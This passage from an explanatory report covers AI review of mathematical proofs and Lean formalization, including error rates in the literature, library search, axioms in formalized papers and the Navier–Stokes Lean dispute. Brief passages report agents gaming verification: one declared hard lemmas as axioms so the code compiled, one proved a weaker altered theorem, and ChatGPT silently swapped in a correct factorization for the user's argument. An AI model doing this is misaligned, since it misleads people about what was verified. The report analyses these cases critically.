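A search for counterexamples misses true theorems with faulty proofs, as well as false theorems for which the model can't construct a counterexample. The search also covered only main theorems, while agents often need a lemma from the middle of a paper. The true share of papers with errors may therefore be higher than the table shows. However, the papers were recent, and theorems that mathematicians have used for decades are probably more reliable.

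If major errors occur independently at the earlier rate of 5.95%, a proof that draws on five such papers has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9405⁵) of relying on at least one with a major error. Such an error wouldn't always invalidate the proof, because a theorem that is false in general can still be true in the case the proof needs.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, describes a smaller check of a few dozen published papers. AI flagged mistakes in five of them, and all five were real. Some of the findings were counterexamples to stated theorems. One mistake was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed certain transformations, although the theorem still seems to be true. A co-author had noticed the same mistake a few months earlier.

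Castillo-Ramirez points out that journals rarely publish corrections, and that experts often know about errors that no one has written down. This is a particular problem for agents, which can search papers but not experts' unwritten knowledge. Castillo-Ramirez would like each paper to have a public record of reported errors, showing whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. An agent could check this record before citing a theorem.

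### What a clean review is worth

An AI reviewer's objection is useful because someone can check it. Castillo-Ramirez notes that if a reviewer claims a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can confirm this in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Many objections also turn out to be right. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a GPT-5 system to look for mistakes in published AI papers, and experts confirmed 263 of 316 reported mistakes (83%).

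A review that reports no mistakes gives the reader no specific claim to check. Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers it didn't flag, and the 83% covers only the mistakes it reported. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* describes a survey of reviewers and conference chairs in which 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught. In the same survey, 46.6% agreed that it had found problems a human would have had difficulty catching.

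To measure how much a reviewer misses, researchers need proofs whose errors they already know. *Agent-Based Auditing of Mathematical Proofs in Research Papers* describes testing an auditing agent on papers with deliberately inserted errors as well as natural ones. The agent maps how a paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems depend on one another, then looks for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so an agent that finds them may still miss errors in a new paper.

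The FirstProof-Eval results show that a clean review can be weak evidence that a proof is valid. In the example with 100 valid proofs out of 1,000, OSVerify passes 473, of which 95 are valid, so a pass raises the chance that a proof is valid from 10% to 20%. If 900 were valid, a pass would raise it from 90% to about 95%. In both cases, the chance after a pass depends mostly on the chance before it. A stronger base model should make a pass more informative, but the Manin constant draft shows that recent models also miss errors.

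A reviewer who finds no problems with a proof's citations can make that result more useful by recording, for each cited theorem, the source they opened, the exact statement they found there, and where the proof establishes each hypothesis. A mathematician could then check a few entries against the sources, starting with the theorems on which most of the proof depends.

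## Proof assistants: what changes when a computer checks the hypotheses

Lean requires an agent to prove every hypothesis of a theorem before using it. This prevents the agent from applying a real theorem to a step it doesn't fit, an error that is hard to see in an ordinary proof. But Lean can only check theorems written in its own language, and most of the research literature isn't. An agent that needs a theorem from a paper has to formalize it or assume it, and if the agent assumes it, someone still has to compare it with the source. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the sentence in the paper. In one test, about four in ten of the statements that Lean accepted failed a review of their meaning.

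### Citing a theorem in Lean

A theorem in Lean works like a function. Its inputs are proofs of its hypotheses, and its output is a proof of its conclusion. *Lean*, an introduction to the system, gives a short example. It defines a whole number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, and then proves:

If n is odd, then n × n is odd.

Given a k with n = 2k + 1, the proof uses 2k² + 2k as the corresponding number for n × n, because (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

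To apply this theorem to 7, an agent has to prove that 7 is odd, which it can do by supplying k = 3. The theorem then shows that 49 is odd, with 49 = 2 × 24 + 1. To apply the theorem to 6, the agent would need a whole number k with 6 = 2k + 1. No such number exists, so Lean rejects the step, even though the theorem is true and the agent has quoted it correctly.

Lean checks the conclusion too. If the next line of the proof needs n × n + 1 to be odd, the theorem's conclusion doesn't match and Lean reports an error. The same check would stop an agent from using Fatou's lemma, which gives an inequality, where the proof needs an equality.

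For theorems in the library, Lean therefore enforces the sufficiency test automatically. Invented theorems fail as well, because a name that isn't in the library produces an error. However, a rejection doesn't show that a hypothesis is false, because Lean also rejects the step if the hypothesis holds but the agent can't prove it.

### Finding a theorem in the library

Mathlib, the main library for Lean, contains more than 267,000 theorems, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*. Choosing the ones that might help with a given proof is called *premise selection*. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites LeanDojo (2023) as an early example. Its prover, ReProver, retrieved theorems from the library while searching for a proof. A later system, REAL-Prover, retrieved theorems at every step. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena,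 Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that REAL-Prover improved on earlier step-by-step provers by more than 10% on a set of algebra problems.

Current agents treat library search as one tool among several. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Code three ways to search. A local search covers the current project and Lean's standard library. Loogle covers Mathlib but requires queries in a strict format. LeanDex accepts questions in ordinary language and searches several libraries at once. Liu and colleagues write that the first two ensure that every theorem the model cites exists and suits the context. Search can establish that a theorem exists, but whether it applies is settled when Lean checks the proof.

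With Claude Opus 4.5, Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam contest. The budget was about $50 for most problems, $300 for one and $1,000 for another. With a tool that first drafts a proof in ordinary language, the agent solved 11 problems, compared with four without it. It solved the remaining problem after a separate agent took on part of it. The comparison didn't vary the search tools, so it doesn't show how much library search helped.

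Requena and colleagues tested search as one component of an agent that writes a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. They added the agent's components one at a time on 100 Putnam problems. Feedback from Lean gave the largest gain, a memory of earlier attempts the second largest, and search the smallest. The search component covered both Mathlib and the web, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of library search.

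The gain is small even though the agent's most common errors were choosing the wrong Mathlib theorem or proof command, or misusing the right one. The agent can use feedback from Lean to correct such errors, which may also be why access to the literature added so little in the earlier Lean experiments.

The finished agent proved 54.7% of the problems in the full Putnam benchmark, and its cost averaged $12.60 per problem across all the benchmarks. On the 100-problem sample, models working alone proved about 5% with 20 attempts per problem.

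### When the theorem isn't in the library

Mathlib has 267,000 theorems, far fewer than the 9.2 million statements in TheoremSearch, and some fields have hardly any coverage. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) mentions a formalization by Armstrong and Kempe, who believe it is the first of any major theorem in the modern theory of partial differential equations.

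If a theorem is missing, an agent can formalize its proof and the proofs of everything the theorem depends on. This now works even for very large results. Claude has produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the length of Mathlib.

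*Learn then Bet* (2026) lists those axioms, which are three basic rules of logic: two statements that imply each other are equal, one can pick an element from any non-empty collection, and related objects become equal when a construction groups them together.

It takes less work to declare the missing theorem as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean still checks that the axiom, as written, fits the step, but it can't check that the axiom matches the source.

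Suppose an agent declares the dominated convergence theorem as an axiom but leaves out the dominating function g. For the tall thin rectangles, every integral is 1 and the limit function has integral 0, so the axiom implies that 1 = 0. Any statement can then be proved in Lean from this contradiction. Lean would accept the cited theorem as sufficient only because the agent had dropped a hypothesis. Someone would have to compare the axiom with the textbook to find the error. Even an accurate copy would be false if the published theorem were false.

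*Causal Smith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes a run in which an agent declared the hard lemmas as axioms instead of proving them, and the code compiled. This is easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a proof uses. Lean also warns when a proof contains "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof.

A third option is to make the cited theorem a hypothesis, so that the formal result begins "if the cited theorem is true, then". *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) does this for most of the results it cites. Readers can see the assumption in the statement, but it doesn't appear in Lean's list of axioms.

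That list can therefore show nothing unusual even when a lot remains unproved. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a paper about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, uses only the three standard axioms, but its Lean code doesn't define the equations or their solutions. The formal theorems are about sequences and functions of time, and they are connected to fluids only through their hypotheses, some of which are classical facts from the literature. The paper explains this openly, but someone who checked only the axioms would miss it.

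### What seven formalized papers assumed

In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) tested how much a formalization has to assume. Their system, Theo, formalized main theorems from two OpenAI manuscripts and five papers presented at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The table lists the five STOC papers first.

| Subject of the paper | Assumed beyond Lean's three axioms |
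|---|---|
| The direct-sum conjecture | Nothing |
| Placing a facility at the median | Nothing |
| Fractional and integral covers | A bound from the paper itself |
| Recovering probabilities from damaged copies of a string | A theorem about log-concave functions; an estimate for binomial coefficients |
| Mixtures of two bell curves | A theorem about zeros in the heat equation; an implicit function theorem; a property of zeros of analytic functions |
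| Unit distances in the plane (OpenAI) | Two results about algebraic groups of symmetries, by Golod and Shafarevich and by Shafarevich |
| Cycle double covers of graphs (OpenAI) | Fleischner's splitting lemma; a theorem on packing spanning trees; Veblen's theorem on splitting graphs into cycles |

Theo can mark a lemma as a published result and admit it as an axiom. Language models then compare the axiom with the cited result, both directly and by translating the Lean code back into English. For the unit-distance paper, people also checked both axioms against the sources. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues defend admitting published results as axioms by comparing it to peer review, in which referees check a paper's own proofs but seldom those of the theorems it cites. If someone later formalizes a cited theorem, the formal proof can replace the axiom.

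The number of axioms is a poor guide to how much remains unproved, although they describe it as "an honest readout of each paper's self-containedness". Pham's paper on covers needed only one axiom, but it was a central step that Theo couldn't prove. The published proof relied on a lemma that is false as stated, and Theo found a counterexample that Lean verified. The paper's theorem may still be true. The graph theory manuscript needed three axioms, but all three are classical results with published proofs.

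For the direct-sum paper, Theo proved two cited theorems from scratch instead of assuming them as axioms. A formalization can also avoid an axiom by proving less. For the paper on medians, Theo left out a claim that the paper supports only with numerical calculations. For the paper on bell curves, it formalized the theorem that six averages determine the mixture, but not the paper's main contribution, a learning algorithm.

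### Statements that change in translation

Even with no extra axioms, a Lean theorem may differ from the one in the paper. In another of Tan and Syrgkanis's runs, the model altered a hypothesis and so proved a weaker theorem than the paper claimed. A loose definition can be worse, because if every object satisfies it, a theorem concluding that some object does is trivially true. Lean gives no warning in either case.

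Chen and colleagues measured how often Lean accepts an unfaithful translation when their system, Turing Agent, translates theorems from theoretical computer science. With GLM-5.3, Lean accepted 139 of 143 translations, but a separate model judged only 82 of them faithful to the original. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 142 and 88. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model judged faithfulness, but the gap is large.

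Several tools reduce how much a person has to read. With Comparator, someone reviews a short file that contains the theorem and its definitions but no proof, and the program confirms that the finished proof has the same theorem and definitions. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) lists each hypothesis of the Lean theorem beside the corresponding assumption in the original paper, and marks any hypothesis that the paper doesn't state. The paper's author can then confirm the hypotheses one at a time without reading the Lean proof.

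Theo tests new definitions by trying to prove familiar facts about them. If an agent mistakenly defined "odd" as n = 2k, for example, it could not prove that 3 is odd. After a failed test, the agent knows to check the definition, though the definition may be right and the proof just hard.

### The dispute over the forced Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time when a force acts on the fluid. The paper came with a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines, by Liu's count. Formalizing and checking the proof took 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

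In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct. They begin with a simple example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was not the argument the user had written.

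They found similar differences in OpenAI's work. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it is weaker. The formal proof still succeeds, so it evidently didn't need the stronger bound. But an agent that cited Lemma 8.6 because "the paper is verified in Lean" would be relying on a bound that this Lean theorem doesn't establish.

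In the other main example, the paper bounds the effect of pressure by citing a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead combines a simpler property of the operator with another inequality, and arrives at a different bound. The Lean check therefore doesn't show that the paper cited the theorem correctly or that the theorem's hypotheses held.

Liu describes the dispute as partly about whether the formal statement matches the informal one, but these examples concern intermediate steps. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the main theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. A reader who wants to cite the main theorem can therefore rely on the Lean proof after checking the formal statement, but should look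 for any lemma in the Lean code before citing it.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving ambiguities in the text can require answers that no algorithm can compute. This doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking a particular statement.

### From papers to checked proofs: Archon and Turing Agent

Archon, the agent that formalized Rethlas's answer to Anderson's question, starts with the written proof and a folder of the papers that the proof cites. It splits the argument into Lean statements with missing proofs, then proves them. It uses a search engine called LeanSearch to check whether Mathlib already contains a result. If not, Archon formalizes the result, using the paper as a guide.

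In this way, results from six papers became part of the checked proof instead of extra axioms. Archon also filled in steps the papers had left out. When a published argument relied on definitions missing from Mathlib, Archon looked for a different argument. Comparator confirmed that the final theorem matched a version people had reviewed and that the proof used only the standard axioms.

The project used about 70% of one week's usage limit on each of three $200-a-month subscriptions, or roughly $100 in fees. An expert writing 150 to 250 lines of Lean a day would need about 80 to 130 working days to produce as much code. But subscription fees can greatly understate the cost of computing. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues paid about $1,200 for the subscriptions behind Theo's seven formalizations, and the same usage would have cost $13,681 at pay-per-use prices.

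Help from a mathematician can also save time. When three lemmas remained, the developers ran Archon with and without a person's proof outline. It finished in 2 hours 12 minutes with the outline and 3 hours 43 minutes without it. Archon didn't follow the outline's approach, but it used some of its intermediate results. The developers ran each version only once, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

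Turing Agent also starts from a written proof, but it searches Mathlib and a computer science library called CSLib instead of research papers. Once Lean has accepted the whole proof, another agent compares it with the written argument and flags any essential step that is missing or replaced. This comparison addresses the problem in the Navier–Stokes case, but it again relies on a model's judgment.

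Chen and colleagues used Turing Agent on three of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts that still lacked a complete Lean proof. For two of them, the new Lean proof covers less than the manuscript's full result. One manuscript constructs matrices for number systems of *positive characteristic*, in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. The Lean proof covers the corresponding result for characteristic zero, where this never happens, and takes its main argument from a theorem OpenAI had already formalized.

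Another manuscript is about adding random conditions to a logic problem with n variables until no solution remains. The main result is that the variance of the number of conditions needed grows in proportion to n. Turing Agent proved 108 auxiliary claims to show that the variance grows no faster than this. The claim that it grows no slower depends on a published theorem by Wilson, which the Lean proof doesn't include. Anyone who cites the manuscript for the full result still has to check that Wilson's theorem applies.
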